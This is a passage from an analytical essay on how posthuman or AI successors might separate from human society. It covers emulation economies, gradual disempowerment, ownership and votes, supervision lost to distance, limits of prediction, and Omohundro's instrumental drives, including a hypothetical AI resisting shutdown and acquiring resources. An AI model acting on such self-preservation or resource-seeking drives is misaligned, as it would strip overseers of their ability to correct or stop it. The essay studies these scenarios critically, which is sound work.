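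The economist Robin Hanson describes successors who think much as we do, but far faster. In *The Age of Em* (2016), engineers scan human brains in enough detail to run working copies on computers, which Hanson calls "ems", short for emulations. Employers can make as many copies of a good worker as they can afford to run, so wages fall towards the cost of the hardware and energy, and ems take over nearly all work. The economy might then double every month or so. Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, and thinks the era might last only a year or two by the human calendar, which would be one or two thousand years for the ems.

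To posthumans who think a thousand times faster than humans, a week of public consultation would feel like 19 years, and a government's four-year term like four thousand. The two societies could separate without either refusing to deal with the other, because human procedures would finish too late to affect anything.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a milder version, in which technology advances ten times faster but people do not speed up. Problems arise because some processes lag behind others. If they all sped up equally, the same history would just happen sooner. Living through a tenfold acceleration would be like living through the twentieth century while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.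 By the same arithmetic, a thousandfold acceleration would be like being awake for about one minute a day.

Ems would start out with human memories and languages, and an em could slow down to talk to a human friend. In principle, this makes separation caused by a difference in speed the easiest kind to reverse. But if ems usually ran a thousand times faster than humans, an em that spent an hour at human speed would fall about six weeks behind its colleagues, so few employers would want to pay for that time. A rule that slowed all ems equally would remove this disadvantage, but it might be hard to enforce, since ems running at full speed would have six weeks to look for loopholes in every human hour.

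One reply to Hanson is that nobody may ever copy a brain well enough. AI that learns from data has advanced much further than brain emulation since he wrote, so his ems may never get the chance to dominate an economy. This weakens his scenario more than the argument about pace, which applies to any mind that runs on fast hardware. His own account is also partly reassuring, because humans who owned land, shares or other assets could grow rich as the em economy grew, even though they no longer worked in it. This point about ownership comes up again, with more at stake, in the debate about institutions.

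### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a separation that happens without anyone moving away. They think economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because of voting, strikes and boycotts, but more because these institutions have always needed people. Firms need workers, and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and a population that mostly obeys the law without being forced. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

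Suppose AI does more and more of this work better and more cheaply than people. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. Less income goes to wages, so what people want has less influence on what companies make. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Culture also loses a safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers used to fail with them, but machines could keep spreading it. Each change makes the others harder to resist. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but the companies that profit from replacing them would have more money to spend on lobbying against it.

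Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have a shrinking say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because machine industries outbid them for land and energy. Rising wages early on could wrongly suggest that the worry is overblown. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last one.

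This route is an awkward fit for Roden's picture of a part breaking away from the whole, because here the whole keeps running where it is and proves able to do without people. Once machines handled energy, repair and copying, the machine economy would pass the test for living outside human society, even if its offices were still in London.

#### Would owning the machines be enough?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough, the researcher Tom Davidson replies that people could lose their wages without losing their income, because they would still own the capital and capable AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If they did, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the hardware, and governments could tax anything left over. Davidson therefore expects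 power to become concentrated in a small group of people. He also considers a future in which engineers have learned to make AI do what people want, but every human loses power anyway. He guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people want.

Beren Millidge disagrees in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Before the Industrial Revolution, European aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the political system. Within one or two hundred years, they were at best a minor force, in some countries without any violence. Millidge thinks this happened because the valuable assets changed from farmland to factories and railways, and the aristocrats couldn't buy a share of everything new, since much of the growth came from small firms that needed little outside money. Even today,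 an ordinary investor cannot buy a share in every start-up. He adds that owners never capture all the value their capital helps to create, so independent AI agents could accumulate some of the rest and reinvest it.

The comparison supports both sides. Readers of Millidge's post pointed out that the surviving heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average, although others replied that most of the old landowning class has disappeared. Becoming a comfortable duke with no influence would be relative disempowerment, which many people would accept. Another reader noted that the aristocrats depended on managers and industrialists who were building their own fortunes, and that the aristocracy might have kept its position if a large share of those people had wanted only to enrich it. This seems to me the crux of the disagreement. The ownership reply is therefore about as strong as the case for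 expecting AI managers to stay loyal to their owners.

It also does little for people who own almost nothing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which workers save out of their wages, so they can't save if their labour income disappears. As automation nears completion, labour income collapses if and only if the amount of work left to people, multiplied by a term for the productivity of the surrounding economy, falls to zero. Fast enough growth could therefore keep wages up even when very few human tasks remain. If growth is too slow, workers would have to buy their share of the machines while they still had wages.

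Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) explain in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that the owners of physical capital would benefit by default. Once AI can do every essential mental task, the scarce input is the physical capital it needs, such as computers and robots, and the owners' share of income rises towards the whole. They measure inequality among Americans today with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In their model, income that goes to autonomous AI has the same effect on domestic inequality as income that goes to foreign owners, because people at home receive neither.

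This makes the disagreement between Davidson and Millidge less important for most people than it first looks. Someone with no savings would be outside the new economy whether a few billionaires owned the machines or the machines owned themselves. The difference is that the state could still tax or imprison the billionaires, at least while it could enforce its laws on them.

Governments could also try to replace the old tie with a new one. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals by how much control they give citizens. With a basic income, people receive cash and rely on the state to keep paying. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, while "universal basic capital" gives the shares to the citizens themselves. The extreme version adds a kill switch, so that each citizen owns some machinery and can shut it down, much as workers can withdraw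 their labour by striking.

Trammell and Ho do not assume that such a drastic measure is necessary. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly, and these transfers need not stop. But this precedent is only partly reassuring, because pensioners once worked, they vote, and most voters hope to become pensioners.

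#### Votes, revolts and the means of going back

A political reply is that people would keep their formal powers even if nobody needed their labour. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a legal vehicle for AI agents called the A-corp, relies on this argument. Humans would still elect representatives and regulate AI, and they could tax its income to support those who had lost their jobs.

These powers would be less useful if people no longer understood what they were voting on. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a widening gap between what AI agents can do and what humans can practically check. Companies then have a private incentive to use unverified systems, and using one AI to check another gives false confidence if both tend to miss the same errors. The result could be a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply while human control declines. A parliament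 could keep full legal authority over such an economy but have no reliable way to tell whether its laws were working.

Formal authority can therefore outlast real influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the loss of influence as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring it. Officials can check whether such means still exist. If a tax office automates its decisions but keeps enough trained inspectors to take them over again, it can reverse the change within a year. If it has trained no inspectors for thirty years, its staff may no longer understand the work they would have to take over.

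People might also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows them down. They describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although disruptive technology has often provoked revolts. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He also expects large differences between countries, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers differently. A global, permanent change would have to overcome both the resistance and these differences.

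Jedlička is right that passivity is an odd assumption. But he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and differences between countries help only if a cautious country can safely fall behind a reckless one. Resistance makes the timing and route much less certain than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but people who resisted might still not get their influence back.

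There is little direct evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to hand over a decision that should reflect the user's values. In some conversations, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the answers unchanged. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which applied to fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gave feedback might explain this.

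Users also approved of these conversations more often than average, which suggests that people may hand over decisions willingly and that companies may earn good ratings for letting them. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on whether institutions such as ministries and companies still need their staff, which can't be learned from single conversations.

They give no timetable, but the process they describe would probably take years or decades, longer than in Hanson's em scenario. Davidson finds this reassuring because people could study the problem as it developed and use AI to help solve it. I think he is right that a slow change is easier to correct than a sudden one. But if wages rise before they fall, the public may see little reason to act when acting would be easiest.

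### Distance

In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec treated intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and expected them to leave Earth and spend most of their future in space. They would not need air or food, and they would find plenty of sunlight, raw material and room there. Biological humans would mostly stay on Earth and live for a time on taxes paid by automated companies.

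In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart proposed instead that advanced minds turn inward, towards ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers, until they effectively drop out of the visible universe. This would explain why astronomers have found no sign of older civilizations. But they would also find no sign if there were no older civilizations, so this is weak evidence for his idea.

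A better reason to take part of this idea seriously is that communication delays would seem longer to faster minds. Light takes up to about 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a question and its answer can take 40 minutes. To a mind that runs 1,000 times faster than ours, that would seem like about 28 days. Even on Earth, a signal to the far side of the planet and back takes at least 0.13 seconds, which such a mind would experience as more than two minutes. These minds would therefore have good reason to stay close together, whether or not they ever shrank out of sight.

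Distance mainly prevents real-time supervision. If a robot on Mars starts to drill in the wrong place, an operator on Earth sees it several minutes later, and a command to stop takes several more minutes to arrive. European governments ran colonies for centuries despite delays of weeks or months by choosing their governors carefully and controlling supplies, though they lost quite a few of those colonies.

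People on Earth would begin to lose supervision of the machines on the day of the launch, but the machines would not be independent until they had built a complete local industry. Until then, people could stop the shipments. Afterwards, they would have to send an expedition, which might travel for months while the machines multiplied. Smart's inward-turning minds would be easier to reach, because they might never leave their data centre, and humans could cut the power as long as they still ran the grid. But there would be no launch to license, so the authorities would have to notice the change some other way.

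### The four routes compared

The enhancement programme would by default spread its changes through the population instead of creating a separate class. If the enhanced children choose their partners without regard to enhancement, 98 of every 100 partners will be unenhanced. With ten thousand enhanced births a year (an illustrative figure), there would be thousands of mixed matings a year, and by Wright's formula, about ten per generation are enough to keep two groups similar. The ministry should worry more if enhanced adults begin to marry mainly one another. The machine settlement, by contrast, starts at a distance from Earth and is weakly supervised from the first day, and fast processors would make every communication delay longer relative to the speed at which the machines think. If Earth comes to rely on the settlement's metal, separation could also happen by the economic route.

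| Route | What breaks the tie | What still holds | How fast | Can it be undone? | Running cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding | Families stop intermarrying, and laboratory changes may make mixed couples infertile | Language, work, trade and shared infrastructure | Generations by engineering, millions of years by drift in a large group | Mostly, through wider access, mixed marriages and clinics | Enhancement programme, if enhanced adults marry mainly one another |
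| Mind | Successors stop using language, or have no lasting self to deal with | Energy, repair and any members who can still converse | Perhaps many lifetimes, though one untaught generation could lose the skill | Yes, while interpreters remain to teach it | Neither at the start |
| Economy and pace | Institutions no longer need human labour, or human decisions come too late | Ownership, votes, taxes and the power to switch machines off | Years or decades for institutions, a year or two for Hanson's ems | Yes, while people keep the skills and the means to take decisions back | Machine settlement, if Earth comes to need its metal or its machines think much faster than people |
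| Distance | People can no longer supervise or intervene in time | Supplies that only Earth can make | Supervision weakens at launch, and dependence ends when local industry is complete | Yes, while Earth can withhold something essential | Machine settlement, from the first day |

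## What can be known about posthumans in advance

All four routes depend at least partly on technology that nobody has finished building. An official who must decide before it is finished would want to know whether a disconnection will happen, what the successors would do, and what it would be like to be one of them. We could know one of these without knowing the others. Zoologists can predict that a bat will leave its roost at dusk and find insects by their echoes, but they cannot say what hearing the echoes is like for the bat. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes this comparison about posthumans, whose experience might be as inaccessible to us as a bat's.

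### Whether a disconnection will happen

Roden thinks reliable evidence will come very late. Many unrelated technologies might produce a disconnection, and nobody knows yet which of them would work. He argues that if a proposed technology breaks no law of physics, the only sure proof that it is feasible is a working model, and he gives controlled nuclear fusion as an example. So nobody will have reliable grounds for thinking that a technology that could cause a disconnection is feasible until somebody has a working model of it, and by then the power to cause a disconnection will already exist.

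This argument treats a lack of sure proof as a lack of reliable grounds, but engineers often have reliable grounds without sure proof. The designers of the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima never tested a complete one beforehand, because they were already confident that it would work. Parts of a technology also tend to work before the whole does. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but nobody has yet built a fusion power station. The machine settlement would likewise refine metal and repair its own drills long before it made a processor. Roden's worry is most serious for a technology whose last missing part could arrive suddenly, such as software that anyone can copy as soon as it works.

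Roden also thinks it plausible that any disconnection would be "diachronically emergent", a term he takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A feature of a process is diachronically emergent if nobody can infer it from the starting state, so it appears only as the process runs. A simple example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which uses a grid of squares that are either live or dead. In each generation, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. One starting pattern of only five live squares takes 1,103 generations to settle down. Nobody knows how to work out the result from the rules without going through the generations.

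Anyone can still learn the result in advance by running the pattern on a computer. Diachronic emergence therefore only rules out predicting the result without working through the steps. A disconnection is harder to test in advance because a faithful trial might itself be a disconnection. A complete test of a self-sufficient machine industry, for example, would require building one. Humphreys adds that this kind of ignorance lasts only until the first case. After one settlement had become independent, people could predict what a second one of the same type would do.

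#### Frege, Boole and the computer

Roden supports his pessimism with the history of computing. The syntax of programming languages derives from formal languages that George Boole, Gottlob Frege and others developed in the nineteenth century. He argues that forecasters at the time had no comparable industry to learn from, so they could not have predicted the enormous effects of such abstract work.

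The period offered more clues than he acknowledges. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace suggested that such a machine might compose music. In 1870 the economist William Stanley Jevons showed the Royal Society a keyboard-operated machine that drew logical conclusions using a version of Boole's methods. An alert observer could have foreseen machines that reason, though hardly social media or automated share trading.

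The analogy also fits the two running cases badly. Boole was not trying to build a computer, but the consortium is trying to build machines that copy themselves, and the ministry is trying to raise cognitive ability, so we can see where their projects might lead without tracing an obscure chain of discoveries. The analogy fits better with research that nobody has yet connected with posthumans. The Notre Dame reviewer warns that we might notice we have crossed a bridge only when we look back from the other side, in which case any precautionary rule that depends on early signs could fail.

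#### Detail and outline

A process can be unpredictable in detail and still have a predictable outline. In the Game of Life, a square can come to life only next to a live one, so anyone can know without running the game that after a hundred generations no live square will be more than a hundred squares from the original pattern. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) cites a more general result by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some processes with no computational shortcut become predictable if one ignores small-scale details.

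This helps only if the outline includes what one wants to know. A rough forecast might cover how fast the settlement could grow, but not whether it would keep selling metal to Earth.

### Must posthumans be persons or speakers?

Some philosophers think we already know a good deal about every possible agent. Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, calls the resulting view anthropologically bounded posthumanism and sets it out roughly like this:

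1. All agents satisfy certain constraints on thought and action.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer that these constraints apply to all agents.
3. Humans know that they are agents, so they can correctly infer that all agents satisfy the constraints.
4. Posthumans would be agents.
5. Humans can therefore correctly infer that posthumans would satisfy the constraints.

Philosophers disagree about what the constraints are. Wennemann holds that agents must be persons, while Donald Davidson held that agents with beliefs must have a language. For example, a dog seems to know that its master is home, but if its master is also the president of a bank, it is unclear whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home. Davidson saw no way to settle such questions about a creature that cannot speak.

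The philosopher Robert Brandom bases thought on the social practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who sees Spiderman climbing a building is entitled to say so, but they are entitled to say that Peter Parker is climbing it only if they know that the two are the same man. Speakers keep track of what they and others are committed and entitled to say, and for Brandom this scorekeeping gives their words meaning. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things only reacts to them, because it doesn't keep track of any commitments or entitlements.

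If any of these philosophers were right, an official could count on posthumans to understand promises and be open to argument. Roden instead defends the unbounded view, which holds that we can learn the nature of posthuman agency only from experience. On this view, posthumans might be sociable speakers or something nobody can imagine before meeting them.

His case against Brandom uses a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit the rule for addition, but they also fit a rule that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 5 for all others, so we cannot tell from their past behaviour which rule they were following. Brandom accepts this and replies that rules exist because people treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect.

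But Brandom also has to explain how creatures without language could have begun to do this, and the same puzzle arises there. When a doorkeeper lets in somebody with a ticket, this fits the rule that ticket-holders may enter, but also the rule that they may enter only if they were born within five miles. If the doorkeeper has one of these rules in mind, that is already the kind of thought Brandom set out to explain. If an interpreter has to decide which rule it is, Brandom has to explain interpreters too. Roden concludes that the theory relies on a kind of agent it does not explain, so it cannot establish what all agents must be like.

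*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) suggests that parts of Brandom's later work on Hegel respond to this problem. Even if that response fails, the objection shows only that Brandom has not explained how speakers arose, not that agents of any other sort are possible.

The bounded view has a worse problem for practical decisions. Its supporters can always protect it by refusing to call anything an agent unless it speaks or gives reasons. Machines that mined, repaired themselves and made copies of themselves in silence would then not be agents, but they would still be mining, and the official would have learned nothing about them. Roden's own requirement of self-maintenance is less informative about minds but covers the things an authority might have to deal with.

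### Dark phenomenology

Phenomenologists study experience by reflecting on what it is like to have it. Some, including Edmund Husserl, hoped this method would show what any experience of a world must be like. If it did, we would know something about posthuman minds before any existed. Roden argues in *Nature's Dark Domain* that the method cannot guarantee such knowledge.

Roden's first premise is that reflection can reveal the structure of experience only if having an experience gives some understanding of its nature. His second is that some experience, which he calls "dark", gives no such understanding. A dark feature of experience can affect what people feel and do without making them any better at describing it.

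The evidence is that people can tell apart more things than they can recognize again. Listeners can distinguish over a thousand differences in frequency, but even trained musicians can identify far fewer musical intervals, and they often overlook tuning errors about as large as the smallest difference people can hear. People can distinguish about ten million colours but have about thirty words for them. In an experiment by George Sperling, people saw twelve letters and numbers for a twentieth of a second. They said they had seen all or nearly all of them but could name only about four.

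These results vary in strength. The count of thirty colour words is weak evidence by itself, since people recognize many faces they cannot name. Roden acknowledges that Sperling's subjects may have overestimated how much they saw. But this gives us little reason to trust reflection, because people who misjudge how detailed their experience is also understand it poorly.

Roden then extends the argument from colours and sounds to time. Husserl thought that each moment of hearing a melody includes the present note, a trace of the notes just past and an anticipation of those to come, and that this structure changes continuously, without gaps. To check this, someone would have to examine the flow of experience at finer and finer scales without end, which nobody can do. Reflection therefore cannot confirm Husserl's account of time in human experience, let alone establish how time must work in every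 mind.

The philosopher Evan Thompson accepted that some experience is dark but objected to what Roden concluded from this. He argued that phenomenology can not only collect reports of experience but also supply science with new concepts and models. Roden agrees in his reply, *Evan Thompson on Dark Phenomena* (2014), that phenomenology can be fruitful in this way. He denies only that it gives "future proof" grounds for saying what experience must always be like.

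That modest conclusion seems right. It removes a reason to expect posthuman experience to resemble ours, without giving us a reason to expect it to differ. It also means we seem to have almost no hope of knowing what being a posthuman would be like, since people only partly understand even their own experience. Philosophers call an experience transformative if, among other things, nobody can know what it is like without having it, and becoming posthuman would be an extreme case.

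### Agents that can change anything about themselves

Roden's boldest argument concerns hyperplastic agents, whose power to change any part of themselves survives every change they make. Suppose that the taste of milk brings back unpleasant memories. A human might need hours of therapy to get over this, whereas a hyperplastic agent would find the relevant connections in its brain, or whatever it had instead, and cut them. Roden, in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, argues that humans could not understand such a being. He borrows the first two premises from Davidson:

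1. Every mental event is also a physical event.
2. No strict laws connect physical descriptions with mental ones.
3. A hyperplastic agent changes itself physically, so it cannot reliably infer what it will believe or want afterwards.
4. Its past experience is little help, because a rule of thumb that held for one design may fail for the next.
5. Ideas such as belief and desire are therefore useless to it for predicting itself or others of its kind.
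6. Humans interpret one another by means of those ideas, so they could not interpret hyperplastic agents.

Davidson defends the second premise by arguing that we attribute beliefs by making sense of a whole person, and can always revise those attributions as we learn more. If a woman says it is raining but goes out without a coat, she may not believe what she said, or she may enjoy getting wet. Deciding between these explanations requires a judgement about her as a whole, which no measurement of her brain includes.

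But prediction can be reliable without strict laws. Anaesthetists put people to sleep every day without a law that connects chemistry with consciousness. Roden answers in his fourth step that anaesthetists work with bodies of a stable design. This is true, so his argument depends on how much a hyperplastic agent would change.

An agent that can change any part of itself can also choose to keep some parts as they are. If it wanted to finish a project that would take a century, it would have good reason to protect whatever kept it committed to the project. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose speculations about self-improving machines gave Roden the idea of hyperplasticity, expects such machines to do this. Interpreters would then have something stable to work with. Roden himself wrote in 2018 that hyperplasticity is an ideal limit, and that significant degrees of it may be impossible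 in a world like ours.

A being that people can't interpret could still be predictable. Meteorologists forecast hurricanes without attributing beliefs to them. Similarly, people who couldn't understand a machine's thoughts could still notice that it ran on sunlight and was building more solar panels, and use this to predict some of its behavior.

Roden has become less hopeful about understanding posthumans. In 2013 he argued that nothing makes them uninterpretable in principle. Humans would be unable to understand a being under any conditions only if the human mind had some essential limit, and he rejects essences. He even thought that interpreters between the two societies might make "Posthuman Studies" a real subject. His optimism was premature, because a limit on human understanding need not be essential to last as long as it matters to anyone.

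Roden's later argument about hyperplastic agents calls them "radically uninterpretable", although he means that we could not understand them without giving up the concepts we use to understand ourselves. This is compatible with his earlier view if people can acquire other concepts, but he now puts more emphasis on what interpreters would have to give up than on what they might achieve. By 2018 he was writing that nobody can project onto posthumans any of the constants that philosophers have found in the human world. Even this claim lets us assume that the laws of physics would apply to posthumans, because philosophers did not find those laws by studying humans.

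### Foreseeing results without foreseeing actions

Vinge thought that nobody could predict what would happen after superhuman minds arrived. Yampolskiy gives a short proof that no person could accurately predict all the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. Someone who could predict them all could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

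Yampolskiy's proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence is weaker than it looks, because someone who runs an exact copy of a program can predict its decisions without being clever. Even if the proof worked, it would show only that people cannot accurately predict every decision. A beginner at chess can often see that a grandmaster will recapture after losing a queen, and Yampolskiy grants that people may still predict a superintelligence better than chance.

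He also discusses what writers on AI call Vingean uncertainty, which means being less sure what a very capable agent will do but more sure of the outcome. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which moves it would choose, but they could predict that it would try to win. In 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

This sort of prediction requires knowing the agent's goal. The rules of chess give Deep Blue its goal, but the settlement's machines choose their own projects, so the comparison fails on the most important point. Even knowing the goal would not be enough, because, as Yampolskiy points out, there are many ways to reach any given result, and most have bad side effects. An official might correctly predict that the machines would double their output of metal, but not that they would do it by throwing debris into the path of passing ships.

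Bostrom, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, suggests predicting the first superintelligence's goals from the people who build it. They could influence its values, and its technology would then let it shape the world to match. Forecasters could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out what each would lead to. This works only if the builders can give a machine the values they intend and the machine keeps them.

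### Goals that serve most other goals

Some predictions about posthumans may be possible even when nobody knows their final goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". He later listed six: protecting themselves, acquiring resources, copying themselves, preserving their goals, becoming more efficient and improving themselves. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess can't win while it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. A faster processor would also help it win, as would the money to buy one. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence because agents with different final goals converge on the same means.

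The argument assumes an agent that has lasting goals and acts on them consistently. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* objects that AI systems can be highly intelligent without having goals of their own, because developers optimize them to perform tasks, whereas natural selection made animals that cared about survival. This is a good reason not to assume that everything that reasons well has the six tendencies. The objection applies much less to the machine settlement, because its builders want machines that keep going, copy themselves and find things to do.

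A successor also won't necessarily act on every reason it has. A chess robot has a reason to acquire money, but it may also have reasons not to steal it, such as the risk of being caught. A successor with modest aims might stop once it had enough. So an official may be able to use instrumental convergence to predict what a goal-directed successor would find useful, but not how much of it the successor would take or from whom.

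### Competition among successors

If there were many successors, some would spread faster than others. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that this could gradually remove most of what we value. Beings who put everything into growth would outcompete those who spent time on art, play or conversation. He also imagined uploaded minds that replaced parts of themselves with more efficient modules until nobody conscious was left.

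A small difference is enough if it lasts. Suppose two groups of machines start out equal, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 9 per cent because it spends a little on other things (the figures are illustrative). After t years, the first group is larger than the second by this factor:

(1.10 / 1.09)^t

The factor is about 2.5 after a century and about 96 after five centuries, when the second group would make up one per cent of the total.

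However, growth at this rate could not continue indefinitely in the asteroid belt, because one tonne of machinery growing by 10 per cent a year would outweigh the whole belt in under 450 years. After that, the groups could grow only by taking material from each other or going elsewhere, and the advantage might pass to whichever defended itself best. We can predict from selection that successful reproducers will become common, but what makes them successful depends on circumstances that keep changing.

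Selection also needs differences that parents pass on, and machines that checked each copy for errors might have almost no such differences. Bostrom thought a single power could prevent the outcome he feared by controlling everyone's evolution. Selection can be slow to catch up with what people want; modern humans, for example, use contraception. Selection is therefore a better guide to the distant future of a large, divided population than to the first decades of a settlement.

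### Physical limits

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the laws of physics let us rule out some futures even if we cannot choose among the rest. Signals between Earth and the settlement will travel no faster than light, even if posthumans send them. At a typical distance in the asteroid belt, sunlight delivers about 187 watts per square metre, so a square kilometre of solar panels there cannot supply more than about 187 megawatts. That limit is still generous, because a human brain uses about 20 watts, so 187 megawatts could power more than nine million brains, and machines might need far less energy per thought.

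Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro's company, adds that mathematical proof and the difficulty of breaking codes would constrain even a superintelligence. A proof does seem as secure as anything could be, if its assumptions describe the real machine. The security of codes is less certain, because mathematicians have not proved that the ones in common use are hard to break.

People have also been wrong about physical limits. In 1862 Lord Kelvin argued that the Sun had probably shone for less than a hundred million years, because no energy source he knew of could have kept it going longer. It has shone for about 4.6 billion years, powered by nuclear fusion. Kelvin was right that the energy had to come from somewhere, but his list of possible sources was incomplete. An official should therefore rely on the speed of light and the conservation of energy, but be more careful with claims that sunlight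 is the only power source the machines could have.

### How well people have forecast

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports some 28,000 forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected over about two decades from 284 experts on politics and economics. He later wrote that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

In a 2023 study, Tetlock and three colleagues gave long-range forecasters a better chance by choosing two things that seldom change, which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. The forecasts dated from 1988 and 1997 and covered events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as the forecasts reached further ahead. So some long-range forecasting works, at least where change is slow and there is a history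 to study, but there is no history of disconnection to study.

Forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists estimated an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records, estimated 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One such result could be chance, but the participants also underestimated progress on several other tests.

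Even an accurate forecast of AI capabilities would not be enough to estimate the chance of a disconnection. An AI could outperform every lawyer and accountant and still depend on people for chips and electricity. Machines may also be able to pass examinations long before they can build a complete industry in space.

### What to assume, estimate and leave blank

An official could sort the claims in a forecast by how much evidence supports them. Leaving something blank means that the decision should not depend on a guess about it, which is different from treating its probability as zero.

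An official may assume that:

- successors will be unable to send signals faster than light or create energy from nothing;
- any successors that last will get energy, materials and repairs from somewhere;
- successors with lasting goals will have reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources, though they may have stronger reasons not to;
- clear evidence that a technology allows disconnection may come only shortly before it does.

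An official may give a range for:

- the date when machines first make processors in the asteroid belt, with room for surprises in both directions;
- how fast the settlement could grow, given its supplies of energy and material;
- how many enhanced adults will marry one another, based on how often people now choose partners with a similar education;
- how long faster-growing successors would take to outnumber the rest, if there were several competing groups.

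An official must leave blank:

- the probability that any disconnection will ever happen;
- the purposes that successors will choose once they can set their own;
- whether successors will use language, keep promises or have lasting selves;
- what it would be like to be one of them, if it would be like anything.

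## How separated successors would treat the humans left behind

Separation does not determine how successors would treat the humans left behind. Machines that no longer needed processors from Earth could ignore the planet, trade with it, look after its inhabitants or mine the ground under them, and each outcome depends on different conditions.

| Outcome | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
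| Departure | Successors live elsewhere and leave the Earth alone | They can live elsewhere, and have no reason to come back for what they left |
| Indifference on shared ground | Successors use the same land, air and energy as people, without regard for them | What they do happens to leave people enough to live on |
| Guardianship | Successors protect people and provide for them | They care about people in a way people could live with, and go on caring |
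| Trade | Each side supplies something to the other | People have something that successors cannot get more cheaply, including by taking it |
| Displacement | People lose the resources they need to live | Successors gain from having those resources, can get them, and have no strong enough reason not to |

Successors could displace humans without hating or fighting them. In the worst version of gradual disempowerment, machine industries would do this by outbidding people for land and energy. Bernal's human zoo would be a kind of guardianship, although the people in it would not have agreed to it.

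### The case for departure

Like Moravec, people who expect successors to leave point out that machines can do without much of what keeps humans on Earth, such as air and water. *Why Artificial Intelligence Won't Kill Everyone* (2017), a post on the blog Marginally Clever, gives the example of the Voyager probe, which fired a set of engines for the first time in 37 years when it was 13 billion miles from Earth. A solar panel in space near the Earth also gets about seven times as much sunlight as the average panel on the ground, which loses light to nights, clouds and the low sun. On this view, successors that could live almost anywhere would have little reason to fight over the Earth with humans, who can live only here, and would leave instead.

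The economist Noah Smith, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), gives a reason to think successors wouldn't need all of space either. An AI that could rewrite its own desires could choose easily satisfied ones, and would then have no use for unlimited energy or land. He thinks humans are moving in the same direction, because as societies get richer, their consumption of goods levels off and they spend more on services.

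The human trend is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the world as a whole extracts more than three times as much material each year as it did in 1970. An AI would also be unlikely to rewrite its desires if it tended to preserve its goals, as Omohundro expects.

### The reply that successors could have both

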